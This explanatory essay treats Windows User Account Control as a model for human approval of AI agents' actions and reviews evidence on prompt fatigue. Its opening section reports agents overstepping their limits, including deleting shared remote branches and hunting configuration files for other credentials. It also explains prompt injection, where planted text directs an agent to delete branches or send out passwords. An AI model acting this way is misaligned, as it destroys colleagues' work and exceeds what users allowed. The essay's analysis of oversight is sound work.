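# Windows User Account Control as a model for approving AI agents' actions, and the evidence on prompt fatigue

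## Administrator rights, AI agents and approval prompts

User Account Control (UAC) is a security feature that Microsoft introduced with Windows Vista in 2007 and has kept in later versions. It takes administrator rights away from programs when a user logs in, and gives them back to a single program after the user agrees to a prompt. Many AI agent products now work similarly. The agent, a language model that can run commands or send messages, has limited rights and stops for a person's approval before it does something consequential. Windows users have been answering such prompts for almost twenty years, and their responses are some of the best evidence on whether a person's approval makes an agent safer.

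### What an administrator account can do

The type of account a Windows user has determines what that user's programs may do. A standard account is enough for everyday tasks. Microsoft's *Understanding and Configuring User Account Control in Windows Vista*, a guide for IT departments, lists connecting to a wireless network, changing the desktop background and changing one's own password as examples. An administrator account can also install and remove programs and device drivers, add or delete other people's accounts, and copy files into the directories that hold Windows itself.

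The difference between administrator and standard accounts matters mainly because a program normally runs with the rights of whoever started it. If someone reads email as an administrator and a malicious attachment takes over the mail program, the attacker can change system files or turn off the firewall. The same attack on a standard account does less damage, but it can still do a good deal, because any program a person runs can read that person's documents. UAC never changed this, as the security engineer Jesper Johansson points out in *The Long-Term Impact of User Account Control*.

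Least privilege is the principle that every program and user should have only the rights the job requires. It limits the damage from accidents as well as attacks, since a badly written program with few rights can't break much. Before Vista came out, Merrifield recommended the principle to Windows users in *Using a Least-Privileged User Account*, arguing that it would make it harder for malicious software to infect a machine and spread to others. Merrifield conceded that almost all Windows users still used an administrator account for their daily work.

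Johansson put the share of Windows users with administrator rights at over 90%. In *User Account Control*, a 2008 post on Microsoft's engineering blog, Ben Fathi counted machines instead and reported that 75% had a single account with full administrator rights, excluding those in companies and in homes with parental controls. By either measure, standard accounts were in the minority.

This had more to do with the design of Windows and its programs than with carelessness. Windows 95 and 98 had no security model for users, so developers assumed their programs could change anything on the machine. Windows NT and its successors had standard accounts, but the setup program for Windows XP made every account an administrator by default. Fathi noted that people also wanted to control their own computers. Anyone who chose a standard account soon ran into problems. Microsoft's *Why User Account Control?*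 describes programs that checked for administrator rights before they would run, although nothing they did required those rights. On XP, standard users couldn't even change the time zone. To install a program, they had to log in to a second account or use the Run As command to borrow that account's rights.

Users ran as administrators because their software required it, and developers kept writing software that required administrator rights because nearly all their users had them.

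### Withheld rights and the person's decision

Vista made two changes, though most users noticed only the second. First, it withheld rights by default. Even when an administrator logs in, that person's programs start with roughly the rights of a standard user, because Windows attaches a reduced "access token" (the record of what a program may do) to them. Second, it added a prompt that lets the user decide when to grant a program more rights. If the user agrees, the program starts with full administrator rights, which Microsoft calls elevation.

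People at Microsoft gave different accounts of UAC's main purpose. Fathi wrote that UAC was "really about informing you" before any change to the system, which makes the prompt central. A year later, Mark Russinovich wrote in *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control* that the primary goal was to get more people running with standard rights, which makes the prompt a convenience. He argued that if people had to switch to an administrator account for every administrative task, most would switch once and never switch back, and developers would have no reason to change their programs. Johansson took a similar view and added that prompts should become rarer as developers fixed their software.

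Russinovich said that Microsoft had held this position since before the launch, though both he and Johansson were writing after Vista's prompts had become notorious. Johansson blamed Microsoft for part of the confusion, because its security guide for Vista had presented UAC as the main defense against malicious software.

Whatever Microsoft intended, evidence that users decide badly at the prompt is not necessarily evidence against withholding administrator rights by default. If a study found that people click yes to nearly everything, that would count against the prompt but much less against the default, because a program that never requests administrator rights runs without them, however careless the user is. Developers who want to spare their customers the prompt would also still have a reason to write programs that don't need those rights.

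The two parts depend on each other to some extent. If a malicious program can bring up a prompt and the user always agrees, withholding rights adds only one click to the attack. Johansson expected attackers to do this whenever they found no better way in. Careless approval therefore undermines the default wherever harmful programs can trigger a request. Estimating how often that happens requires evidence about actual programs and users.

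### What an AI agent is, and how its actions go wrong

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A chatbot asked about a messy folder will reply with advice, while an agent can list the files, move some, delete others, look at the result and decide what to do next. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent for programmers.

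One chore people give AI agents is tidying a code repository, which stores files and their history. Programmers make their changes on "branches", separate lines of work that keep one person's unfinished code out of another's way. Local branches exist only on one programmer's machine, while remote branches sit on a server that the whole team may use. Old branches pile up in both places. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, selected those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local branches. Colleagues may have been relying on the remote ones, and any work without another copy would be lost.

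Anthropic attributes this case to overreach, which it calls "overeager" behavior. The agent understands the goal and is trying to help, but goes further than the user would approve. Another agent in the company's incident log hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) studies the same problem with a simulated agent that exceeds the user's request with no attacker involved.

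An agent can also be wrong about the facts. It may mistake a shared branch for one it created, or a live database for a test copy. Its actions would be within its instructions if its beliefs were true. Such a mistake can be hard to distinguish from overreach. When a user said "cancel my job", for example, an agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name without finding out whose it was.

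Planted instructions, usually called prompt injection, differ because they involve an attacker. Agents read web pages, files and the output of other programs, and any of these can contain text written to redirect them. A document in the repository might contain an instruction to delete certain branches or send a file of passwords to an outside address, and the agent might treat it as part of its task. Anthropic lists one further cause, a misaligned model that pursues a goal of its own, but said when it described the system that it was not seeing this in practice.

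A prompt can in principle stop a harmful action whatever its cause, because the action waits for the user's answer. But how well the user can judge the action depends on the cause. If the agent oversteps its task, users need only compare the action with what they wanted. If it makes an honest mistake, they may be no better informed than the agent, since they may not know whose branch it is either. Planted instructions can produce a command that looks routine, and the user may never have opened the file that contains them.

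The wording of the prompt can make this worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents harming people's files and attributes 31 of them partly to prompts that showed a command without its effects. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks ordinary, but whoever approves it also approves any code in the script.

### Approval gates and high-impact actions

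An approval gate is a point where an agent must wait for a person to allow its action. Saltzer and Schroeder described the same general idea in their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They called a rule that someone must follow before gaining access to an object a "prescript". Prescripts were meant to discourage abuse by making room for human judgment about whether the access was needed.

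Requiring approval for every action would make an agent nearly useless, so designers try to sort actions beforehand. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement. Deny rules block some actions, and allow rules, which are standing permissions for a class of actions, let low-risk ones through without a prompt. The user decides on the rest. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts a tier between permission and prompt, in which the user gets a notice and has perhaps 30 seconds to cancel before the action becomes final.

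Ideally, only high-impact actions reach the person, meaning those that are hard to undo or that affect money, data, security settings or other people. Examples from Anthropic's default rules for its automatic reviewer include mass deletion of cloud storage, turning off the logs that would reveal a problem, running code copied from an outside repository, and changing shared resources that the agent didn't create. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a scale for grading harm that starts at 0 for overwriting a scratch file. Deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

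The type of command is a poor guide to its impact. Deleting a local branch and deleting a remote one take very similar commands, but only deleting the remote one can destroy a colleague's work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, therefore suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action. Rules for deciding which actions need approval can be so cautious that people face a stream of harmless requests, or so lax that they are never asked about the harmful one.

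### Habituation, approval rate and catch rate

A stream of harmless requests takes up people's time and can also make them answer less carefully. Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something repeated, such as a dialog box. Prompt fatigue, which writers on AI agents often call approval fatigue, is the loss of care in answering prompts as their number grows. The terms overlap, but habituation comes from repetition itself, while fatigue also includes weariness and the wish to get on with the job. Fathi was already worried in 2008 that Vista's users were "responding out of habit".

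From the outside, habituation can look just like well-earned trust. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), which examines how people review code written by agents, tries to tell them apart by looking at reviewers' effort. It argues that reviewers who were merely learning that the agent does good work would approve more of it but inspect it as closely as before. Instead, they wrote 28% fewer comments as their approvals rose, which the paper takes as a sign of habituation. This is suggestive at best, because a reviewer with good grounds for trust might sensibly look less closely too, and the paper allows that some of the decline may be rational. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that people may also approve because they have a deadline.

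Some people stop answering prompts altogether and have the agent's actions approved automatically. Users had done this in 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, which explains that they could otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session.

For those who do answer, two measures are useful. The approval rate is the share of all prompts that people approve. The catch rate is the share of dangerous requests that the reviewer, human or automatic, refuses. A high approval rate does not necessarily mean a low catch rate. Someone who receives a thousand requests, one of them dangerous, and refuses only that one has an approval rate of 99.9% and a catch rate of 100%.

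The approval rate is easy to collect because a product's ordinary records contain it. Measuring the catch rate requires knowing which requests were dangerous, which usually means planting some. Anthropic has published both rates for Claude Code. Users approved 97% of permission prompts. In a separate experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers refused it, a catch rate of 13.6%. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they may have been less careful than programmers whose own code was at risk.

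## User Account Control in Windows Vista

### Two tokens at login

When someone logs in, Windows creates an access token, and the programs that person starts run with it. The token lists the user's account, the groups the account belongs to, and its privileges, which are powers over the whole computer, such as backing up everyone's files. Each file and setting has its own list of who may read or change it. When a program tries to open a file, Windows compares the program's token with the file's list.

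Vista gives an administrator two tokens instead of the single, full token that XP gave. According to Allen's *Windows Vista Application Development Requirements for User Account Control Compatibility* (2007), Windows creates the second token if the user belongs to any of a list of powerful groups or has any privilege beyond the five that every standard user has. This second token is a filtered version for everyday use, and Windows holds the full token in reserve. A user with a true standard account gets only one token, because there is nothing to filter.

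The filtered token names the same user but has lost nearly all the privileges. The user can still shut down the computer or change the time zone, for example. The administrative groups stay in the token, but Windows uses them only to deny access. Russinovich explains in *Inside Windows Vista User Account Control* why Windows doesn't delete them. Suppose a file's access list denies access to administrators but allows it to another group that the user belongs to. If the filtered token left out the administrators' group, the denial would no longer apply, and the user would have more access with reduced rights than with full ones.

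Windows then starts the desktop, a program called Explorer, with the filtered token. Any program the user opens from Explorer inherits that token, so an administrator can read email and browse the web without using administrator rights. The full token stays linked to the filtered one in case a program needs it.

### From a text editor to an installer

Suppose an administrator opens Notepad, the text editor that comes with Windows, and then runs the installer for a photo program.

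Notepad has a manifest, a block of text in which a developer can declare what rights a program needs. Its value is "asInvoker", so Notepad runs with the rights of whatever started it. Explorer started it, so Notepad gets the filtered token and no prompt appears. The user can save a letter among their own documents, but Windows blocks them from saving it in the Windows directory.

The installer has to copy files into the Program Files directory, which the filtered token doesn't permit. A recent installer has the value "requireAdministrator" in its manifest, which always triggers a request for elevation. Older installers have no such entry, so Windows tries to identify them by looking for words like "setup" or "install" in the file name and for byte sequences typical of common installer kits. Users can also request elevation by right-clicking a program and choosing "Run as administrator".

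According to Allen, the first attempt to start the installer fails with an error code that means "elevation required". Explorer then passes the request to the Application Information Service, a part of Windows that runs with system rights. The service checks the machine's policies, since a company may forbid elevation, and then shows a prompt. The screen dims, and the user has to answer before doing anything else.

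An administrator sees a consent prompt with buttons for Continue and Cancel. A standard user sees a credential prompt, which asks for an administrator's name and password. Microsoft calls this an "over the shoulder" elevation because it expected a parent or technician to lean over and type the password.

If the user cancels, the installer doesn't start. If the user agrees, the service starts it as a new process (a running copy of a program) with the full token. Notepad and the desktop still have the filtered token. After a credential prompt, the installer runs with the full token of the other person's account.

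### What one approval covers

Microsoft told developers that Windows has no function that lets a running program elevate itself, so elevation always means starting a new process. A process with the full token can't go back to the filtered one, so it keeps administrator rights until it closes, and anything it starts has them too. If the installer opens the photo program when it finishes, a user who agreed to an installation may end up editing photos with administrator rights.

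Consent under UAC covers a whole program for as long as it runs. The user doesn't approve each file an installer copies or each setting it changes. But the approval doesn't extend to unrelated programs, and Windows doesn't save it, so running the same installer again the next day brings up the same prompt.

Microsoft wanted users to feel that they were approving a task. Allen told developers to ask once per task and return to standard rights when the task was done. For example, if someone deletes a batch of files and some of them need administrator rights, approving the first prompt should cover the rest. Microsoft repeated this advice in its design guidelines for the Windows 7 period, telling developers to keep a program elevated until it no longer needed the rights. With more frequent prompts, each approval would have covered less, but Microsoft considered repeated prompts for one task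 tedious.

Allen gives a change to the firewall settings as an example of the process working well. The user clicks a link marked with a small shield, which shows that a prompt will follow. After the user consents, a settings window opens with the full token. When the user clicks OK, the window closes and the elevated process ends, so the elevated rights last only as long as the task.

Just-in-time elevation in Vista is narrow only if the developer has put the administrative part of the program in a separate process. Allen preferred that arrangement but acknowledged that marking the entire program as needing administrator rights was less work. Someone who elevates a program marked that way to change one setting gives it full rights for everything else it does, for as long as it runs.

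### What the prompt shows

A digital signature lets Windows check who published a file and whether anyone has altered it since. For signed software, the prompt displays the program's icon, description and publisher. For unsigned software, it displays a generic icon, the file name and the words "Unidentified Publisher".

In Vista, the prompt's color shows the program's source. Blue-green means that the program is part of Windows, gray that another publisher signed it, and orange or yellow that Windows can't verify the publisher. Red means that the machine's policy blocks the program. Current versions of Windows use gray for both Microsoft's components and other signed software, according to Microsoft's *How User Account Control works*.

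These colors show how well Windows can identify a program's origin, not how much damage the program could do. For example, a disk-formatting tool that comes with Windows can erase a drive, even though its origin is known.

Windows writes the prompt, and the program making the request does not control the wording. *User Account Control Prompts on the Secure Desktop*, written by a program manager in 2006, said the information came from sources Windows could check, ranging from signed certificates to the file's name and location. This prevents a malicious program from adding a reassuring explanation, but it also prevents a legitimate program from explaining why it needs administrator rights.

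Most importantly, the dialog doesn't show what the program will do. Russinovich noted that it only identifies the program, which may then open other files, load more code and communicate with other programs. A Details button shows the command line that will start the program, but this is little help to most people.

Some prompts did not even identify the program. Allen describes programs that ran their components through a general-purpose part of Windows, so the prompt named only "Windows host process (Rundll32)". Allen told developers to stop doing this because users could not tell what they were approving.

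### Using context to judge a request

Since the prompt contains so little information, users have to judge it by what they were doing when it appeared. Hiskey, who led the UAC team, wrote *Reducing Elevation Prompts in RC1* while Vista was still in testing, and hoped users would learn that a prompt is probably fine if it follows something they just did, but that they should cancel it if it appears while they are reading email.

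The same post answers a common complaint that Windows asked for permission immediately after the user had double-clicked the program. Windows lets programs send keystrokes on a user's behalf, which speech input for disabled users depends on, but malicious software can send them too. Windows therefore can't determine whether a person or another program opened the installer, and the prompt serves partly to confirm that a person was involved.

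Vista also delays some prompts that would otherwise appear at every login or interrupt unrelated work. If a program requests elevation during login, Windows blocks it and displays an icon that the user can click later. If a download finishes in the background and its installer needs elevation, Windows shows a blinking taskbar button instead of opening the prompt immediately.

A reader commenting on Jim's post pointed out a weakness in Hiskey's rule. Someone working in a large window may assume that any request comes from that program, even if a different program with no visible window made it. Jim replied that a request without a window should make people more careful. That expects a lot of someone busy with something else, and it is least likely to help during an installation, when the user expects a prompt and has little reason to study it.

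### The secure desktop and integrity levels

In early test versions of Vista, the prompt was an ordinary window next to the program that had triggered it. From the second beta onward, Microsoft moved it to the secure desktop, a separate screen like the login screen. Only trusted system processes can run there. The dimmed desktop in the background is just a picture, which Microsoft included so that people wouldn't lose track of what they were doing.

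Jim gave two reasons for the change. On the ordinary desktop, a malicious program could cover the publisher's name with a false one. It could also show the mouse pointer in the wrong place, so that a click meant for Cancel landed on Allow. The secure desktop blocks both tricks, so the user is at least answering the real prompt.

Malicious software can still display an imitation of the whole screen. An imitation consent prompt is useless to an attacker, because only Windows can start a program with the full token, and clicking a fake button doesn't make it do so. But an imitation credential prompt can steal a password, so Microsoft offered an optional setting that makes users press Ctrl+Alt+Delete, which other programs can't intercept, before entering one. A yes-or-no prompt is therefore safer against imitation than one that requires a password, though only a password can stop a child from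 approving an installation.

Integrity levels protect a program after the user approves it. The elevated installer shares a desktop with the user's other programs, and after a consent prompt it also runs under the same account. Windows normally lets programs under one account interfere with each other, so without integrity levels any of them could take over the installer and use its rights.

Vista therefore gives every process a level: low, medium, high or system. Ordinary programs run at medium and elevated ones at high. Internet Explorer runs at low in its protected mode because it is so exposed to attack. Windows checks the level before the usual permissions. By default, a process can't change anything at a higher level than its own, even if the user's account would allow it, and it can't read the memory of a higher-level process, which might contain passwords. A related rule stops it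 from sending keystrokes or mouse clicks to a higher-level program's windows.

Malicious software running at the medium level can't simply click through the photo program's installer. Even a compromised browser at the low level can still read the user's documents, because for ordinary files the rule restricts only changes.

### Removing the need for a prompt

Much of the work on UAC went into making elevation unnecessary. Microsoft reviewed the operations that required administrator rights on XP and found many that standard users could perform safely. XP treated changing the time zone as equivalent to changing the clock. An incorrect clock can disrupt security protocols, but the time zone only affects how the time is displayed, so Vista gave changing the time zone its own privilege. XP also required administrator rights to switch Calculator between its standard and scientific layouts, because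 the setting applied to the whole machine. Vista stored the setting separately for each user.

Hiskey's team let standard users install all critical Windows updates without a prompt, but not remove updates or choose which ones to install. If malicious software triggers the installation, the machine only becomes safer. This design is arguably better than any prompt, because the operation is so narrow that it hardly matters who requests it.

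Microsoft couldn't rewrite other companies' programs in this way. Many of them stored their settings in Program Files or in the system-wide part of the registry, the database where Windows and its programs keep settings, and would have failed with a filtered token. Vista used virtualization to redirect such changes to a private area belonging to the user. In Russinovich's example, an old program tries to create the file Application.ini in the Windows directory, and Windows creates it in a folder called VirtualStore in the user's profile instead. When the program reads the file, Windows looks for the private copy first, then the shared one. The program runs normally without administrator rights.

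The drawback of redirection is that the program operates as if it had changed something that it hasn't. Allen imagines two sales representatives who share a computer. One saves a file of sales data under Program Files, and Windows redirects it to that person's private area. The other logs in and can't find it. If the second person saves a file with the same name, the computer has two versions, and neither user is warned.

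Microsoft limited virtualization to reduce such confusion. It applies only to 32-bit programs that run without elevation and don't declare the rights they need in their manifests. It also excludes executable files, so a program that tries to update itself fails instead of creating a private version that an administrator wouldn't see. Microsoft called virtualization a short-term fix that it intended to remove, but *UAC Architecture*, in Microsoft's current documentation, still describes it.

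For other old programs, Microsoft supplied small compatibility fixes called shims. Some of these programs check whether the user is an administrator and refuse to run otherwise. One shim makes that check succeed without giving the program any additional rights.

### Elevation as a convenience

In the 2007 article, which calls elevations "conveniences and not security boundaries", Russinovich also presents elevation as a way to keep people on standard rights and so put pressure on developers. Microsoft wanted to keep up that pressure, which helps explain why it refused a popular request to let users exempt particular programs from the prompt, much as users of AI agents can now set allow rules. Hiskey rejected the idea for Windows's own tools because malicious software could start an exempted tool and use it to make changes silently. For other companies' programs, Russinovich worried more that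 developers might have their installers add the program to the list of exceptions and then never fix it. Windows 7 later exempted many of Microsoft's own components but still gave users no such list.

The prompts had to annoy customers enough that their complaints would put pressure on developers, but also be rare enough that people would read them as warnings. Microsoft expected prompts to become rarer as developers fixed their programs, but users were learning how to respond in the meantime. By 2008, Fathi reported, home administrators were approving about nine in ten prompts.

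### Why UAC is not a security boundary

Microsoft's *PsExec, User Account Control and Security Boundaries*, a blog post from February 2007, defines a security boundary as a wall that code and data can't pass through unless a security policy authorizes it. There is such a boundary between user accounts, so a way for one user to read another's files without permission is a security bug. UAC elevation is not a security boundary, so a way around it, however easy, is not in itself a security bug.

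Russinovich wrote in 2009 that an early goal for Vista had been to combine elevation, the secure desktop and integrity levels into an impermeable barrier between standard and administrator rights. Microsoft dropped this goal for usability and compatibility reasons. Jim's post, written before launch, emphasizes protecting the user's decision from deception, which fits the early goal better than the later, less ambitious one.

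Making UAC a real security boundary would have required more of the person at the prompt. Many publishers didn't sign their software, so people often had only a file name to identify a program by. To be sure of approving the right one, they would have had to open the details and check its exact location every time. Microsoft could also have required Ctrl+Alt+Delete before every credential prompt, but chose convenience instead. Microsoft's *Allchin on Vista* quotes the Windows executive Jim Allchin comparing such choices to door locks, which offer little security if people find them too much trouble to use.

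Windows Vista does not completely separate elevated programs from the rest, because doing so would have broken a lot of software. People expect a program to have their usual settings and extensions when it runs as administrator, so it reads them from the same profile that their other programs can change. Malicious software already running under a user's account may therefore be able to influence a program the user elevates and gain administrator rights that way.

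UAC still offers some protection against malicious software. In 2009 Russinovich expected most malware to malfunction under UAC, because its writers had assumed victims would be administrators. But that benefit was likely to shrink. The 2007 post recommends a similar restriction on XP, partly because so few people used it that attackers hadn't bothered to find a way to escape it, but notes that Vista would change this by making such restrictions common.

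For people who wanted a real boundary, Russinovich recommended using a standard account for daily work and switching to a separate administrator account when necessary. Johansson also ranked switching accounts first, followed by a standard account with credential prompts and then an administrator account with consent prompts. Vista used the third option for the first account on a new machine. Microsoft returned to the idea of a separate administrator account many years later, in Windows 11.

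## What users did with Vista's prompts, and what Windows 7 changed

### How people answered

Some of Vista's users let Windows send Microsoft anonymous records of how they used their computers, mainly through the Customer Experience Improvement Program. For the 2008 post, Fathi combined these records with surveys, field tests and laboratory studies. By then people had been answering UAC prompts for more than a year.

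People with administrator accounts on home computers approved 89% of prompts in the original release of Vista and 91% in Service Pack 1, its first major update. Fathi's worry about habit was based on these figures. They exclude anyone who had turned UAC off, as well as standard users, who have to enter an administrator's password and may stop to think while they find it. The figures also come from people who volunteered to send Microsoft their records, and these people may not be typical.

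Even the refusals are hard to interpret because the records don't include users' reasons for clicking Cancel. A user may have spotted a malicious program, opened the wrong file, or been confused by the question.

Prompts were less frequent than Vista's reputation suggests. In the first several months after the release, half of all sessions included at least one prompt. A session ran from login to logout, up to 24 hours. With Service Pack 1, the share fell to 33%. CRN's *Microsoft Exec* (2008), a trade magazine's report from a security conference, gives a matching figure of 66% of sessions without prompts, from David Cross, a manager who had helped develop UAC. Someone with one session a day would on average have seen a prompt on two or three days a week. Fathi thought one reason for the fall was that computers were getting older, since people install most of their software and change most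 of their settings when a machine is new.

Microsoft's *What Percentage of Consumers Have UAC Enabled on Windows Vista?* (2008) found that UAC was on in 88% of consumer sessions, up from 84%. It used data from 9 million sessions from October to December 2007, leaving out computers on Microsoft's own network and pre-release versions of Windows. Many people had believed that most users switched UAC off, and a Microsoft employee checked after reading a claim by the editor of the magazine *Maximum PC* that they did so "after mere moments".

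CRN reported the 88% as a share of users, which isn't quite the same thing. If the people who turned UAC off used their computers the most, the share of users who kept it on would be higher than 88%. Either way, the editor was wrong about most users. But people who kept UAC on didn't necessarily want it, since Fathi admitted that the setting to turn it off was hard to find.

### The effect on software developers

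Cross told the conference that Microsoft had put UAC into Windows "to annoy users", and that changing the habits of users and developers had taken "a heavy hammer".

Developers seem to have responded. Fathi reported that 775,312 different programs triggered prompts in Vista's first months. By August 2008, the number of programs and tasks that did so had fallen 78%, to 168,149.

Developers may not have caused all of that fall. A count of different programs depends on how many computers send in records, and Fathi did not say whether that number had stayed the same. Microsoft also counted a program's installer separately from the program, so the total would have dropped as people installed less. Microsoft fixed some of the programs itself. Before Vista's release, Hiskey's team checked weekly which programs were causing prompts and wrote compatibility fixes for some, including a popular webcam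 program that had requested elevation at every login. The employee who checked the *Maximum PC* claim was still spending much of the working week on such fixes in 2008.

Another of Fathi's figures does not depend on how many computers were reporting. Windows components accounted for 17 of the 50 most frequent prompts in the original Vista and 29 of the 50 in Service Pack 1. Microsoft had removed some of its own prompts in that update, including some that appeared when people copied files. Fathi said its share of the list still rose because other companies had removed theirs faster.

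This is good evidence that UAC changed how people wrote software, and the effect didn't depend on anyone reading the prompts. Customers who approve every request without looking can still complain to the company whose program keeps triggering the prompts. So UAC could have done much of what Microsoft wanted even if the approval rate was as bad as it looks.

The same data were embarrassing for Microsoft, because Windows itself caused about 40% of all prompts. Annoyed customers could pressure a small software company, but they had little influence over Microsoft.

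### What users understood

In one Microsoft lab study, only 13% of participants could say in any detail why Vista was showing them a UAC dialog. Some had forgotten the dialog altogether. When Microsoft tested new designs for Windows 7, 83% of participants could explain why the dialog had appeared. Participants said they liked the new designs because they were simple, highlighted verified publishers, showed where a file came from and asked a meaningful question.

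That is a very large improvement, though Fathi did not say how many people took part or whether the two groups did the same tasks. A new dialog also attracts attention because it is new, and people might pay it less attention after the fiftieth time. More importantly, the study measured whether people understood the request, and someone who knows that the dialog appeared because they opened an installer can still approve a malicious installer.

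Independent researchers also studied what Windows users knew. *Towards supporting users in assessing the risk in privilege elevation*, Motiee's 2011 thesis at the University of British Columbia, describes a study of 45 people carried out with Hawkey and Beznosov. They combined a user study with contextual interviews, in which people are questioned about what they are doing as they do it, and covered both accounts and prompts in Vista and Windows 7.

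Only about 14 of the 45 participants (31%) used the prompts and responded to them correctly. All 45 used an administrator account, and the reason seems to have been mostly ignorance, since 91% didn't know the benefits of a standard account or the risks of an administrator account. They knew only that standard accounts stopped them from doing things.

The sample is small, but it suggests that Microsoft was right not to rely on people choosing standard accounts. Nobody in the study had chosen one, so all of them depended on Windows to withhold administrator rights from their programs. The 69% figure is not the share of dangerous requests that got through, because it is a share of people, not prompts, and it covers how they used the prompts as well as how they answered.

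Motiee nevertheless concluded that prompts could help people, and ran a second study, with 48 participants, on what a prompt should contain. Out of thirteen pieces of information, participants found six the most understandable and useful:

- the program's name
- its origin
- a description of it
- its digital certificate
- the changes it would make
- the result of an antivirus scan

Vista already showed several of these for signed software. It did not show what changes the program would make, which would be difficult to add because Windows generally can't determine what a program will do before it runs. The prompt would have to repeat the developer's claims, and the developer of a malicious program would lie. An antivirus result is more practical because it doesn't depend on the developer's honesty.

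Motiee recommended that each prompt show only a few of the six items, chosen to suit the situation, to give people less to read and to slow habituation. This is plausible, but the participants were judging which information they liked and understood. Their preferences don't show that they would catch more malicious programs if prompts included that information.

### What a 91% approval rate can show

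Neither Microsoft's records nor Motiee's study shows how many dangerous requests people refused. An approval rate of 91% does not prove that they were careless, because if dangerous prompts are rare, people could approve 91% of all prompts while refusing anywhere from 0% to 100% of the dangerous ones.

Suppose that 10 prompts in every 1,000 are dangerous. (Microsoft didn't publish the real figure.) A perfect reviewer would refuse those 10 and approve the other 990, for an approval rate of 99%, which is higher than the rate that worried Fathi. Vista's users approved 91%, so they would have refused 90 of the 1,000. How well they protected their computers depends on whether those 90 included the 10 dangerous ones.

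| Reviewer | Harmless prompts refused (of 990) | Dangerous prompts refused (of 10) | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 10 | 99% | 100% |
| Overcautious but alert | 80 | 10 | 91% | 100% |
| Refuses 9% at random | about 89 | about 1 | 91% | about 9% |
| Refuses only harmless prompts | 90 | 0 | 91% | 0% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

The three reviewers in the middle would look identical in Microsoft's records, although one stops every attack and another stops none. A real person could behave like the last of the three, for example by canceling prompts from legitimate but unsigned programs, which carried an orange or yellow warning, and approving a malicious program with a respectable-looking signature.

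The relationship can be written as a formula. If *p* is the share of prompts that are dangerous, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of harmless prompts that people refuse, then

approval rate = 1 − *pc* − (1 − *p*)*f*

When *p*, the share of prompts that are dangerous, is 1%, the catch rate can move the approval rate by at most one percentage point. The approval rate rose by two points between the original Vista and Service Pack 1. If *p* was 1% in both versions, at least half of that rise must have come from people refusing fewer harmless programs, even if they went from catching every attack to catching none. They might have become habituated to the prompts, or the harmless programs might have become easier to recognize.

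An approval rate limits the share of dangerous prompts a user could have refused, but only if dangerous prompts are common enough. A user who approved 91% of 1,000 prompts refused 90, so if 200 were dangerous, the user caught at most 45% of them. At that approval rate, the limit applies only when more than 9% of prompts are dangerous, and it is hard to believe that the share was that high on home computers.

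Only a test with planted requests, like Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, can show whether users catch harmful requests. Researchers also need to count refusals of harmless requests, because someone who refuses everything catches every harmful request but can't install any software. The figures Fathi published for Vista include no results from such a test.

### Whether it pays to read the prompts

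Security alarms in general are less reliable when the events they detect are rare. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* examines software that monitors computers for break-ins. Because break-ins are rare compared with ordinary activity, even a small rate of false alarms produces far more false alarms than real ones. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in how useful such software can be, and that the rate it needs may be too low to achieve.

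UAC had a worse version of this problem because it did not check for attacks. It prompted for every elevation except those a policy ruled out. In the example above, if the user treats the prompts as alarms, 99 out of 100 are false.

Under these conditions, ignoring a warning might even be sensible. *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) made this argument about security advice in general. Following the advice takes effort from everyone but benefits only those whom an attack would otherwise have harmed, and Herley thought the effort far outweighed the harm from attacks. For example, according to the paper's abstract, reprinted in *Users Rationally Rejecting Security Advice* (Schneier, 2009), all browser warnings about website certificates, which are supposed to confirm a site's identity, appeared to be false positives.

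The argument is weaker for UAC. If it takes 30 seconds to examine a prompt properly, and one prompt in 100 is dangerous, the user spends 50 minutes examining prompts for each dangerous one. Many people would accept that to keep an attacker from taking over their computer. But that only works if careful reading reveals the danger, and Vista's prompt often contained too little information for that. A user who noticed this and stopped reading may have had a good reason.

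Fewer harmless prompts would help, but only a very large cut would raise the dangerous share much. If Windows itself causes 400 of the 1,000 prompts, in line with Fathi's 40%, and all 400 are harmless, removing them leaves 10 dangerous prompts among 600. The dangerous share rises from 1% to 1.7%. For one prompt in ten to be dangerous, Microsoft would have to remove 900 of the 990 harmless ones.

People might still become more careful if they saw fewer prompts, even if nearly all of those were harmless, and Microsoft was counting on this. In *Update on UAC*, a February 2009 post on Microsoft's engineering blog, DeVaan said the company's data showed that the information in the dialog lost much of its benefit as the number of prompts grew. DeVaan concluded that, for the general public, Windows had to present only key information "to avoid the reflex to 'answer yes'".

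### Fewer reasons to ask in Windows 7

Windows 7, released in 2009, kept most of UAC's mechanism. Administrators still got two tokens at login, and elevation still meant starting a new process. Microsoft mainly changed how often the prompt appeared.

Microsoft continued to look for operations that didn't really need administrator rights, as it had in Vista. Russinovich lists changing the size of text and images on the screen and refreshing the computer's network address. Microsoft's *What's New in User Account Control* adds pairing Bluetooth devices and installing drivers from Windows Update. Standard users could also view many system settings without elevation, though they still needed it to change them. Vista had sometimes required administrator rights just to open a settings window. In Windows 7, a standard user could check whether the firewall was on but could not turn it off.

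Microsoft also merged prompts that covered the same decision. Since a 2004 update to Windows XP, Internet Explorer had warned people before running a downloaded program. In Vista, anyone who accepted that warning immediately got a UAC prompt about the same program. The second prompt gave people little new to consider, and they learned that approving one prompt usually leads to approving another. Windows 7 merged the prompts for running installers from the browser, and did the same for file operations and for installing ActiveX controls, which were add-ons for web pages.

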